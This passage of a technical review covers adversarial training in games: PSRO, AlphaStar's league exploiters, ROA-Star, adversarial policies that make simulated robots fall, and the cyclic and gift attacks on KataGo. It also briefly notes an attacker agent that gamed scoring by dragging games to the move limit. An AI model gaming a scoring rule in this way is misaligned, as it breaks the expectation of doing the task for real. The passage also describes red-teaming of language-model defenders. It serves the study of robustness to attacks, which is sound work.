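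In the example, this rule plays A two-thirds of the time and B one-third, which lowers exploitability from 2 to 2/3. In rock-paper-scissors with only rock and paper available, the same rule plays rock a third of the time and paper the rest, for an exploitability of 1/3, compared with 1 for always playing paper. Before anyone discovers scissors, a defender can therefore give up some success against known attackers and lose much less to an unknown one.

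Applying the rule exactly requires searching the attacker's whole strategy space while setting the weights. McAleer and colleagues' practical anytime version instead trains one attacker continuously and adjusts the defender's weights against it. This gives up the guarantee, but the method still did well in a simple game with continuous actions. Ordinary PSRO needed about 5 million practice games before it was as hard to exploit as a randomly initialised agent. The anytime version rarely became easier to exploit from one round to the next and was harder to exploit than PSRO throughout.

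Equilibrium weights can also make the next opponent too narrow. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), a language model writes programs that play repeated rock-paper-scissors. The equilibrium often puts most of its weight on the latest successful counter-strategy, so the next program may beat that strategy but do badly against the rest. Lanctot and colleagues guarded against this by giving every agent in the population a minimum weight. In their poker experiments, exploitability was lowest when they spread 40% of the total weight evenly across the population.

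### Overfitting to training partners

Lanctot and colleagues also made an early measurement of how far agents overfit to the partners they train with. They trained pairs of agents by ordinary reinforcement learning, with each agent treating the other as part of its environment, and repeated the run with nothing changed but the random seed. Then they took the first player from every run and had it play 100 games with the second player from every run. Their measure, joint-policy correlation, compares the average combined score of pairs that trained together, D̄, with that of pairs that trained apart, Ō:

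$$R_-=\frac{\bar D-\bar O}{\bar D}$$

The main game was laser tag on a grid, where each agent sees only part of the map and scores a point by hitting the other twice.

| Map | Trained together | Trained apart | Loss | Loss after population training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34% | 6% |
| Medium | 23.06 | 9.06 | 61% | 13% |
| Large | 20.15 | 5.71 | 72% | 15% |

The losses in the table follow from the average scores. For the medium map, Lanctot and colleagues report losses of 62.5% and 8.2%, which don't match their averages.

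The unfamiliar partners had used the same algorithm on the same map, so they were neither stronger nor deliberately different. A different random seed was enough to cause the loss. The last column shows the results for a parallel version of PSRO with ten levels, in which each agent trains against a mixture that includes agents from lower levels. Most of the benefit came from the first few levels. On the large map, the loss fell to 24.6% with three levels, 15.6% with five and 15.0% with ten.

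This is good evidence of overfitting but weaker evidence about how the agents would fare under attack. The score adds up both players' points, and players lose no points when tagged, so a lower score means the two agents tagged each other less often. It doesn't measure how badly a hostile opponent could beat either of them. The effect also depended on the game. The losses were only 0.3% when the agents collected apples and 2.2% when they walked to their destinations, presumably because neither agent had to react much to the other.

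Lanctot and colleagues could measure exploitability directly in Leduc poker. PSRO won more against a fixed set of opponents than a neural-network form of fictitious play did, but its exploitability levelled off, and fictitious play ended up harder to exploit. They suggest that PSRO had learned to punish flaws in weak opponents, which left it somewhat further from equilibrium. Developers who compared the two only on known opponents would have picked PSRO.

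### The spinning top

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that the number of opponents a population needs depends on how good the players already are. They picture a game as a spinning top, where height is skill and the width at each height is the variety of strategies that beat one another in cycles at that level. The shape can be enormously wide in the middle. It narrows toward the upper end because there are few ways to play nearly perfectly, and toward the bottom because it is also hard to lose to everyone.

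"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. In the proof, each player uses harmless early moves to signal an identity number, reads the other's number, looks up who is supposed to win, and then plays to win or lose. Go leaves room for at least 1,000 bits of this signalling before the result is settled. No person would play like this, but the strategies exist, and a training method that tried to cover all of them would never finish.

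The argument about population size is easiest to see in a simplified game made of layers, where every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one and cycles occur only within a layer. If each new agent must beat everyone in the current population, it can't come from a layer below the best agent's, because it would lose to that agent. It can come from the same layer until the population contains that whole layer, and then it must come from a higher one. A population with room for the whole layer therefore keeps improving, while a smaller one may drop old opponents and cycle through the same strategies. Until the agents pass the widest layer, the population needs to be as large as that layer. The required size then shrinks as they climb further.

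Training against weak opponents should therefore be inefficient. Around the middle of the top there are many of them, each of which loses in its own way, and learning to beat one may not help against the next. Agents that start higher, perhaps by imitating human experts or searching ahead, should need fewer opponents. Balduzzi and colleagues give another reason to avoid weak opponents. If the chance of winning follows the Elo formula, an agent's chance against a much weaker player is already close to 1, so small changes to the agent barely affect it and provide almost no training signal.

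Czarnecki and colleagues tested the claim about population size on nine real games, including noughts and crosses, Connect Four and a small version of Go. For most games, they sampled about 1,000 agents by varying how far a search program looked ahead and its random seed, and included some that tried to lose. They started with a population of the weakest agents and repeatedly replaced its oldest member with the weakest agent that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but above a critical size, training reached the strongest agents in almost every game. The pattern did not hold in games invented for theory. No population size stopped the cycling in the disc game, and in Colonel Blotto, where players divide troops between battlefields, the variety needed kept growing with skill.

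The weak point for adversarial training is the assumption that strong agents beat weak ones. Czempin and Gleave describe an attacker in a simulated robot game that had to stop the defender getting past. It fell over and curled into a ball, which would be useless against most opponents, but the defender lost its balance. This attacker could not exist in a strictly layered game. Czarnecki and colleagues' more realistic version groups strategies into clusters and requires only that a higher cluster, as a whole and suitably mixed, does at least as well as a lower one. A single strong defender can therefore lose to an attacker that hardly any other agent would lose to. The spinning top model is a reasonable guide to becoming a good player, but it gives much less assurance about a single deployed defender whose opponents are looking for its particular flaws.

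### Approximate best responses and open-ended text

All the convergence proofs above depend on finding the best response. *Multiple Oracle Algorithm to Solve Continuous Games* (2021), which extends double oracle to more than two players, explicitly assumes that every player can solve its optimisation problem to global optimality. If the training method in rock-paper-scissors cannot learn scissors, double oracle stops with rock and paper, finds no response that improves on always playing paper, and reports an equilibrium with an exploitability of 0. The true exploitability is 1, because scissors beats paper.

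If the oracle's error has a known limit, the damage does too. The measured gain of the best attack found, ĝ, is only a lower bound on exploitability, but if no attack gains more than η beyond it, there is an upper bound as well:

$$e(d)\;\le\;\hat g+\eta$$

With reinforcement learning, nobody knows η. Czempin and Gleave point out that even in a transitive game, training can get stuck at a local optimum, or the network may be unable to represent the best strategy. Training a defender against one attacker may then only move it to another local equilibrium, where that attacker fails and a new one succeeds. McAleer and colleagues found that approximate responses worsened results in Leduc poker. When best responses were learned by trial and error, both PSRO and their improved version of it ended up far more exploitable than a standard method that goes through the whole game.

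*Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Adam, Horčík and colleagues, 2020) proved that, even with infinitely many strategies, double oracle gets as close as desired to equilibrium in a finite number of rounds, provided that the strategy sets are closed and bounded, payoffs change continuously with the strategies, and best responses are exact. Continuity matters because it lets a finite collection of strategies stand in for all their near neighbours.

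Text has no such neighbours because it cannot change by tiny amounts. A limit on length makes the set of attacks finite, so double oracle's guarantee applies in theory. But the guarantee may require listing every strategy, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 strings of 20 tokens, so it has little practical use. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021) describes the usual situation in large games, where players keep discovering new strategies and the payoff table keeps growing.

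A language-model defender also has to be useful, so its game isn't zero-sum, and fictitious play may never reach equilibrium in such a game. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes an example that Lloyd Shapley found in 1964, a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose payoffs don't sum to zero.

*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) trained a population of attackers against a defender that stayed fixed or changed only slightly. The training was therefore a search for good responses to roughly one defender. The guarantees above don't apply to it because they require both sides to keep responding.

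Even when both sides learn, the defender practises only on the prompts its attackers send. *MAGIC* (2026), which trains an attacker and a defender together, therefore uses a stricter definition of equilibrium, in which the defender must give the best possible reply to every prompt, including those its attacker would hardly ever send. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) proves that a defender at equilibrium answers every prompt safely, but confirming that training has reached equilibrium would require an exact best response, which no one can compute.

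## League training in StarCraft and other games

Nobody can compute an exact best response in a large game, so the quality of a training population is limited by how well its attackers search for weaknesses. In league training, agents called exploiters train only to find weaknesses in the others. DeepMind developed the method for the video game *StarCraft II* after finding that fictitious self-play did not produce strong agents. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares exploiters to friends who help a human player practise by exposing the player's flaws, even if they can't beat everyone themselves.

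In *StarCraft II*, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and fight in real time. Each controls one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units, so they have to scout to learn what the opponent is building. New strategies are hard to discover by trial and error. For example, an agent that fights well with ground units will do worse if it starts building aircraft, until it has learned to use them.

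### Main agents and exploiters

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the full method. DeepMind first trained a network to imitate 971,000 recorded games by fairly strong human players. This imitation agent played better than 84% of ranked humans, and every agent in the league started as a copy of it. DeepMind then trained 12 agents at once by reinforcement learning, with one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each of the game's three races. The main agents are the defenders, and DeepMind entered only these in matches against people.

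The league consists of the 12 learning agents and a growing collection of their saved copies, which no longer learn. The three kinds of agent differ in which opponents they play, when the system saves a copy of them, and whether they then reset to the imitation agent.

| Agent | Opponents | When a copy joins the league | Reset to the imitation agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% current main agents; 50% all saved players; 15% past main exploiters and old main agents it can no longer beat | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
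| Main exploiter | Current main agents, or their older copies if it is losing badly | After it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Every time |
| League exploiter | All saved players | After it beats every saved player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% of the time |

Suppose the main agents defend poorly against aircraft. A main exploiter tries variations on human play against them and finds that an early air attack usually wins. Once it wins more than 70% of its games against each main agent, the system adds a frozen copy of the exploiter to the league and resets the original. The main agents meet the copy often, because the league matches them more often with opponents they lose to. They learn to defend against it, so the reset exploiter has to look for another weakness.

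A league exploiter looks for strategies that no saved player can beat. Such a strategy may itself be easy to beat, because main exploiters don't target league exploiters. Vinyals and colleagues counted one player as beating another if it won at least 70% of their games. By that measure, they found about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles in the league that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. The exploiters were specialists that often lost to one another, while newer main agents consistently beat older ones.

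Each of the 12 agents used 32 of Google's TPU chips for 44 days, and the league grew to almost 900 players.

### Prioritised opponent sampling

With hundreds of saved players, an agent that picked opponents at random would waste many games on players it always beats. Vinyals and colleagues therefore used prioritised fictitious self-play, in which the chance of meeting an opponent depends on the results so far. Agent A meets opponent B, from a set of candidates 𝒞, with probability

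$$P(B)=\frac{f\big(\Pr[A\text{ beats }B]\big)}{\sum_{C\in\mathcal C} f\big(\Pr[A\text{ beats }C]\big)}$$

They used two versions of the weighting function f, where x is A's chance of winning:

$$f_{\text{hard}}(x)=(1-x)^p,\qquad f_{\text{var}}(x)=x(1-x)$$

The default function, f_hard, gives more weight to the opponents that beat A most often. A larger exponent p concentrates more of the games on them. Vinyals and colleagues don't give the value of p in their description of the method, but DI-engine's *starcraft player*, part of an open-source version of the league, uses a squared weighting to choose among past main exploiters. Main exploiters and struggling main agents use the other function, f_var, which gives more weight to evenly matched opponents.

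Suppose A has three possible opponents, which it beats 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. With p = 2, the weights under f_hard are 0.1² = 0.01, 0.5² = 0.25 and 0.9² = 0.81. They add up to 1.07, so A plays the hardest opponent in about 76% of its games (0.81/1.07).

| Weighting | Opponent A beats 90% of the time | 50% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (fictitious self-play) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| f_hard, p = 1 | 6.7% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
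| f_hard, p = 2 | 0.9% | 23.4% | 75.7% |
| f_var | 20.9% | 58.1% | 20.9% |

The choice of weighting matters most when a league contains a single dangerous specialist. For example, A might face 900 saved players, beating 899 of them in 90% of games and losing to the last, the specialist, in 90% of games. Under equal weighting, A meets the specialist in 0.1% of its games and can ignore it with almost no effect on its average win rate. f_hard raises that share to 1% with p = 1 and 8% with p = 2. Vinyals and colleagues describe f_hard as a smooth approximation to maximising the worst result instead of the average.

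Under f_var, A would meet the specialist no more often than any other opponent, because x(1 − x) is the same for win rates of 90% and 10%. A would never meet an opponent that always beats it. This weighting suits an exploiter that has just been reset, since it can learn little from losing every game, but it would leave a defender's worst weaknesses uncorrected.

### What the exploiters added

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the league in smaller experiments that used one map and only Protoss players. They measured the main agents' Elo ratings and the relative population performance of the whole league.

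| League | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1824 | 62% |

Both measures improved each time, but the Elo ratings are better evidence about the defender, because a league can raise its relative population performance by adding exploiters to its mixture of players, even if its main agents stay the same. The Elo ratings are also imperfect, because the league with both kinds of exploiter had trained against attackers much like those in the test. Of the 57 test opponents, 40 were early main agents and league exploiters from a full league.

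The table compares ways to choose opponents, using only main agents, and shows that a rating can hide an agent's weakness against particular opponents. The last column gives the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents in training | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Half self-play, half prioritised | 1540 | 71% |
| Self-play only | 1519 | 46% |
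| Prioritised only | 1273 | 70% |
| All past versions equally | 1143 | 69% |

Pure self-play was only 21 Elo points behind the mixed method, but it typically lost more than half its games to some earlier version of itself. Any method that brought back old opponents largely prevented this forgetting. The mixed method did so without giving up the fast progress of self-play.

Human games mattered even more than the exploiters. Agents trained without human data reached an Elo of only 149, while those that started from the imitation agent reached 1020. Adding a penalty for straying too far from human play raised this to 1400, and adding rewards for following openings sampled from human games raised it to 1540. DeepMind says even a diverse league would have had almost no chance of finding successful strategies without such prior knowledge. Much of the breadth of AlphaStar's red team therefore came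 from human games, and the exploiters began their search from strategies people already played.

### New strategies and human opponents

To test the main agents on strategies from outside the league, Vinyals and colleagues trained 17 validation agents. Each had to follow one strategy picked by hand, such as early flying units or a cannon rush, in which a Protoss player builds gun turrets beside the opponent's base in the first minutes. No exploiters took part in their training. As the league trained, its main agents beat a growing share of these agents in most of their 160 games. (The caption of the chart has the winners the wrong way round, but the main text says plainly that the main agents improved.)

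This is evidence that league training helps against unfamiliar opponents, but the test wasn't adaptive. The validation agents played their assigned strategies well but never trained against the finished main agents.

The human opponents did not adapt to AlphaStar either. It played anonymously on the game's official server, where it reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races and was rated above 99.8% of ranked players. DeepMind spread the final games over several accounts so that players would not recognise the agent. Vinyals and colleagues say that these conditions measure playing strength but do not directly measure how far opponents could exploit AlphaStar in repeated games. Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a professional who had played an earlier version, said at the time that he could still spot weaknesses in the system.

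Huang and colleagues later found published recordings of games in which Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies, including the cannon rush. They attribute this to AlphaStar rarely scouting what its opponent was building. DeepMind had used the cannon rush as one of the strategies for its validation agents, so AlphaStar's steady improvement against those agents did not mean it could handle all of their strategies when a good human player used them.

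### When exploiters are weak or too similar

Vinyals and colleagues also report that their main exploiters did worse against the main agents as training went on, which they take as a sign that the main agents had become more robust. The exploiters may also have become too weak to find the remaining flaws. Two groups at Tencent rebuilt the league with less computing power and found evidence of this problem.

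*TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) used a league of one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters, all playing Zerg. The system generated games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the whole league used only a few types of unit.

Resetting the exploiters caused much of the trouble. AlphaStar's exploiters could start again from the imitation agent and catch up with the main agents in a day or two. Han and colleagues would have needed more than ten days to give an exploiter the same amount of training. When they shortened the training, the exploiters could hardly catch up with the main agent, which was never reset, and the gap grew over time. Their imitation agent was also weaker than AlphaStar's, so each new exploiter started further behind.

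They made two changes. First, they trained six specialised imitation agents on games that featured a particular unit or strategy, so that exploiters had different starting points. Second, they let an exploiter continue from an earlier one that won 20% to 50% of its games against the main agent. That range kept the new exploiter competitive without letting the descendants of one successful exploiter take over. An earlier design, which always continued from the most successful exploiter, could fill the league with strong but similar attackers and destabilise the main agent's training.

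In week-long comparisons, the main agents from the more varied league clearly outperformed those from the plain copy of AlphaStar's league, although the two leagues as a whole were nearly level. Each league used 64 graphics processors for its exploiters, divided among four in the plain copy and eight in the varied league. So eight weaker, more varied attackers trained a better defender than four stronger, more similar ones. Variety may not be the only reason, because the exploiters in the varied league could also build on earlier ones instead of always starting again. The comparison also used only agents from the two leagues, so it didn't test the main agents against new attackers.

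*Minimax Exploiter* (Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues, 2024) sped up the exploiters in a different way, for the sword-fighting game *For Honor*. A normal exploiter receives a reward only when a fight ends. These exploiters also received a reward during the fight, which was higher when the main agent rated its own position as worse. This requires access to the main agent's internal estimates, which developers have during training. In the same amount of time, the league produced more successful exploiters, and its main agent won between 66% and 80% of its fights against the main agents of three other leagues.

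More exploiters did not always make a better defender. Another league in the same study rewarded its exploiters for avoiding hits. Its best run produced more successful exploiters than the league with ordinary exploiters, but its main agent lost 67% of its fights against that league's main agent. Bairamian and colleagues compared only the best run of each league, so luck may explain some of the difference.

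### ROA-Star: better exploiters and better scouting

Huang and colleagues at Tencent rebuilt AlphaStar and found that, late in training, the exploiters could no longer reliably beat the main agent. Yet, as noted earlier, the same main agent won only 1% of its games against its toughest opponent. That opponent may have been stronger overall, but the main agent clearly still had a lot to learn when its exploiters stopped being useful.

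Their improved system, ROA-Star (2023), directs most exploiters each towards a particular strategy. Huang and colleagues took 193 strategies from human games, each described mainly by the order in which the player builds structures and units. In half of resets, an exploiter starts from the imitation agent and learns one of the strategies that the main agent carries out least accurately. In another 30%, it starts as a copy of the main agent and practises one of the main agent's most successful strategies, looking for small flaws in how the main agent fights. In the remaining 20%, it is an ordinary exploiter.

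A main agent cannot learn to resist a strategy that none of its attackers can carry out, and AlphaStar's exploiters had trouble carrying out unusual strategies. Huang and colleagues tried to teach six such strategies using AlphaStar's reward for following a build order, but the agents never learned to finish any of the six sequences. With a new reward that stopped at the first mistake, and extra training on the correct next item, agents that had reached the last item built it correctly 50% to 80% of the time.

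The second change, opponent modelling, helps the defender directly. A separate network estimates what the opponent is building out of sight, and the agent receives a reward when scouting improves that estimate. Huang and colleagues trained ROA-Star and the rebuilt AlphaStar for ten days each with the same computing power, then tested both main agents against every saved player from both leagues.

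| Main agent after ten days | Rebuilt AlphaStar | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate against its worst opponent | 1% | 44% |
| Average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |

Each main agent had trained with only one of the two leagues, so many opponents in the pool were unfamiliar to it. But nobody trained a new attacker against either finished agent.

Shorter experiments, lasting five days each, test the two changes separately. They measure each main agent's win rate against the worst of the other main agents.

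| Version | Worst-case win rate |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt AlphaStar | 6% |
| With exploiters assigned random human strategies | 12% |
| With opponent modelling only | 19% |
| With ROA-Star's directed exploiters only | 21% |
| With both (ROA-Star) | 50% |

Better exploiters added 15 points and opponent modelling added 13, a difference well within the noise of 100 games per pairing. Together they added 44 points, more than the sum of their separate effects, plausibly because each change depends on the other. An agent that can't tell which attack is coming has to prepare for all of them at once, however many it has practised against. Scouting well also helps little if the agent rarely meets anything unusual. Opponent modelling alone raised the win rate against one early attack from 22% to 52%, but by only 6 to 10 points against three other strategies. The pool for these experiments was very small,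 with six main agents and no exploiters, so the numbers are mainly useful for comparing versions.

Huang and colleagues also gave people a chance to adapt. Three professional Protoss players each played 20 games against ROA-Star, which had trained for 50 days, in two sessions a week apart. The researchers let them study recordings between games and encouraged them to look for weaknesses. ROA-Star took an early lead against all three, but its win rate fell as they learned how it played. It tied two of them 10–10 and beat the third 12–8.

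Huang and colleagues conclude that the professionals found no strategy that could beat the agent consistently. That is true of those 20 games, but the trend favoured the humans. ROA-Star led early and finished level, so it must have lost more of the later games than it won. Twenty games is also very few compared with the millions that a trained attacker would play.

### New attackers against league-trained agents

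The most direct test of a league is to freeze its main agent and train a new attacker against it. Li and colleagues did this in *Street Fighter*, using AlphaStar's league method with four learning agents on each side of the screen. The main agent beat nearly every opponent within the league. But new attackers reached a 94% success rate against it from either side. They won 99% of the time against an agent that had trained only against the game's built-in computer opponent. Li and colleagues also found that people could beat the trained agents fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as defending and kicking low at the right moment.

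This is a poor result for a method designed to remove weaknesses, but the league was small and started without human games. Its main agent trained for about 650 million steps, compared with roughly 190 billion for one of AlphaStar's. It was also not a very strong player, as the built-in opponent had a slightly higher Elo rating than it did on the right-hand side of the screen. A larger league might have done better. Li and colleagues trained each attacker until it stopped improving and reported only its final success rate, so the league agent may have taken longer to beat than the others. Nobody has published the same test on the full-scale AlphaStar.

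League training did better in the much simpler game that *Learning to Contest* (Savcı, 2026) introduces to study fairness. Six agents share a resource over 100 steps. At each step, every agent either claims the next unit or yields. If one agent claims the unit, it gets all of it. If several claim it, part of the unit is wasted and they split the rest. If nobody claims it, it goes to the agent that has the least. The defenders are a team that tries to share fairly, and the attacker is a selfish agent that tries to take more than its share. The team can fight back by claiming the same units as the attacker, but this wastes some of the resource.

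Savcı measures exploitability as the attacker's share divided by a fair share, so 1 is fair and 6 means the attacker takes everything. One team trained against a fixed attacker that claimed every unit, and another trained against a growing collection of learned attackers, a method closer to PSRO than to AlphaStar's league with its separate roles. The table shows how each team did against a newly trained attacker, and how the league-trained team did against the fixed attacker.

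| Share wasted when several agents claim | Fixed-attacker team, new trained attacker | League team, new trained attacker | League team, attacker that always claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.90 | 1.33 | 1.28 |
| 50% | 2.03 | 1.36 | 1.72 |
| 70% | 2.06 | 1.51 | 2.29 |
| 90% | 2.24 | 1.20 | 3.93 |

The league-trained team was clearly harder for new trained attackers to exploit at every level of waste, but the league itself may not be the reason. At the two lower levels, Savcı also trained teams against a single attacker that learned alongside them and against a group of four. All three methods gave similar results, with averages between about 1.2 and 1.5. In this game, it mattered that the attackers learned, but keeping a history of them had no measurable benefit.

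The results at 90% waste, in the last column, are more troubling. The trained attacker took about 20% of the resource from the league-trained team, while the attacker that always claims took about 66%. The new attacker's training had missed a better strategy, which was to repeat one action. Savcı explains this as deterrence. The league-trained team punishes agents that claim too much, so a learning attacker finds that early greed isn't worthwhile. It claims almost nothing for the first three-quarters of the game and becomes greedy only near the end, when the team has little time left to punish it. An attacker that ignores punishment keeps claiming, and the team gives way because fighting back gains it very little when 90% of a contested unit is wasted.

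The league-trained team had therefore adapted to attackers that respond to incentives, and the test used another of the same kind. Savcı proposes running both attackers and reporting the worse result. Simple scripted attacks are easy to add to any test that relies on a trained attacker.

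## Robots and Go programs hardened against one adversary after another

In a league, attackers and defenders train at the same time. Developers can also start from a finished agent, train an attacker that beats it, train the agent to resist that attacker, and repeat. Researchers have tried this on simulated robots and on KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. They then froze the hardened agents and trained new attackers against them.

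### A robot that learned to resist one attacker

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked humanoid robots in a physics simulator. The robots had learned by self-play over at least 680 million steps. The attacking policies trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of that.

In one of the games, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker trained by self-play won 48% of its games, while one trained only to beat this runner won 87%. The second blocker is the attacker mentioned earlier, which curled up on the ground and made the runner fall without touching it.

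The attack depends on the runner seeing its opponent. When Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a fixed, typical starting position, the runner beat the attacker 99% of the time, though it did worse against the ordinary blocker. Blockers that moved at random, or not at all, won less than 1% of their games, so an unfamiliar opponent is not enough to make the runner fall.

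Gleave and colleagues then trained the runner further against this attacker, whose win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. But new attackers, trained against the hardened runner, won at least as often as the first one originally had. They used a different method, lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner up. They also beat the original runner, so it already had this second weakness before the extra training.

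A runner fine-tuned only against the attacker lost its ability to get past the ordinary blocker. Another runner was fine-tuned against either the attacker or the ordinary blocker, chosen at random for each game, and the ordinary blocker's win rate against it rose only from 48% to 57%. New attackers beat both runners.

Attackers also changed their methods in a more recent robot experiment. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), AI coding agents wrote and revised programs over eight generations to attack or protect a simulated car and a walking humanoid. In the fifth and sixth generations of the humanoid experiment, the attackers shifted towards attacking the new defence itself. Each robot had only one run, so this may not be typical.

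Gleave and colleagues were still fairly hopeful. The hardened runner no longer fell when it saw a contorted opponent, so the new attackers had to make contact with it. The researchers suggested training against a growing and more varied pool of opponents.

### Adding more opponents

Czempin and Gleave tested a simple form of this idea by training a defender against n opponents at once. The opponents had the same network architecture and the same goal, and differed only in the random seed used to set their starting parameters. AlphaStar's exploiters, by contrast, had a different role from its main agents. Each opponent trained for as many steps as the defender, so training the whole population took n + 1 times the defender's steps.

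Czempin and Gleave used two small games. One was the laser tag game of Lanctot and colleagues, changed so that a player loses a point when tagged. In the other, Simple Push, two players move around two landmarks, only one of which counts. One player knows which one, and the other has to work it out by watching. They hardened the player who doesn't know, because attackers had much more success against it. In each setting they trained five defenders for 25 million steps, then trained three attackers against each defender for up to 50 million steps.

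In laser tag, attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to get ahead of a defender trained by self-play. Training the defender with a larger population generally raised this number, though the results were noisy and later additions helped less. With a population of 80, the largest tested, attackers needed almost twice as many steps, but still fewer than 30 million. Training that defender took about 2 billion steps, 81 times as many as self-play.

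The advantage also disappeared in longer attacks. Attackers that kept training eventually got ahead of the population-trained defenders on average. Attackers facing the self-play defenders got worse on average after about 20 million steps, so by the end self-play looked like the safer method. Czempin and Gleave attribute that decline to unstable attack training, and I see no reason to treat it as evidence that self-play made the defenders more robust.

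In Simple Push, training against two opponents was much better than self-play, and training against 4, 8 or 16 was no better than training against two. Attackers got ahead only after training for at least as long as the defender had, and even after twice as long they were only slightly ahead. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the game offers only a handful of strategies worth learning. The weakness may also have been easy to remove. No attack worked in this game until they added a channel for messages that have no effect on play, and training against a second opponent may be enough to teach the defender to ignore them.

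Czempin and Gleave think training against a population of opponents is often worth the extra computation, since developers tend to have more computing power than attackers and can limit how often outsiders query the defender. It is not known how many opponents a complex game would need, but they guess that the number depends more on how many distinct strategies the game has than on its size.

### The cyclic attack on KataGo

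In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid and try to surround territory. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the opponent captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo learned the game by self-play. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates who is winning, and a search looks ahead from the most promising moves. A visit, the unit of search, is roughly one position examined before a move. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the KataGo network of December 2023 is already superhuman with 64 visits per move.

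In the cyclic attack, the attacker first places a small group of stones where KataGo will surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring, which the attacker then surrounds from outside while KataGo plays elsewhere as if the ring were safe. Once the ring can no longer escape, the attacker captures all of it, which usually decides the game. According to the researchers' project website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo still confidently predicts a win many moves after it has irreversibly lost.

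KataGo could save itself by first capturing the small group inside the ring. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, even someone who has played for only a few months might find the saving moves. The attacker plays so poorly that amateurs beat it, yet its original version won 97% of games against the 2022 KataGo network at 4,096 visits per move and 72% at ten million.

Tseng and colleagues chose Go because a Go program should be easy to defend. The program is far stronger than any human, the attacker has a limited set of legal moves, and people understand the attack well enough to teach novices how to stop it. They tested three defences. The table shows the attacker's win rate and the defender's search budget. The last column is the attacker's training compute divided by the defender's, including the training of any earlier attacker or defender that either side started from.

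| Defender | Attacker | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo December 2023, seeded positions | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo December 2023, seeded positions | Fine-tuned cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo December 2023, seeded positions | Fine-tuned cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
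| KataGo May 2024, more seeded positions | Cyclic with a bigger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo May 2024, more seeded positions | Cyclic with a bigger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of training | Last attacker in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds of training | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds of training | Fresh cyclic | 512 | 81% | 5% |
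| After nine rounds of training | Fresh cyclic | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Fine-tuned cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The attackers always searched with 600 visits per move, slightly more than a 512-visit defender, but this difference doesn't explain the losses. When Tseng and colleagues removed the attackers' search, the gift attacker and two new cyclic attackers still won between 13% and 29% of their games against 512-visit defenders.

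### Seeded positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developer introduced the first defence, which was to start a small share of self-play games from positions that contained a ring or the beginnings of one. The share was 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent. KataGo learned to beat the original attacker. Researchers then fine-tuned that attacker against the May 2023 network, and it won 188 of 400 games at 4,096 visits, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*.

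Tseng and colleagues repeated the exercise on later networks. In their headline result, fine-tuning raised the attacker's win rate from 0% back to 92%, with 8% of the compute used for the defence and only a slight change of strategy. They give no search budget for the 92%. The win rates in the table, which have budgets, are lower but still high against a program trained against this attack for more than a year.

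They also found a new type of attack, the gift attack, by starting from an early version of the attacker that had not yet learned to build rings. KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason, as if it could take one back. But Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier position of the whole board, and here that rule blocks the recapture, so a group of the attacker's stones that should have been dead survives. In a game that *Positional adversarial training* describes, KataGo's estimated chance of winning is 98% by move 24, and it makes the first damaging gift at move 344.

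The gift attack stops working when KataGo searches much beyond 1,000 visits. KataGo's developer later found that older networks misjudge the same positions, so the seeded training probably did not create the weakness. During training, this attacker also exploited how its games were scored. It dragged out 59% of them to the move limit, where the program decided the winner from an unfinished board. Tseng and colleagues started counting these games as losses, and the attacker eventually stopped dragging them out.

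In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attacker and the latest cyclic attacker to the training. By May, the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker lost all 200 of its games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned another cyclic attacker that made a bigger ring and won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits. The robustness gap between the two cyclic attackers was 72 points, although both used the same basic trick.

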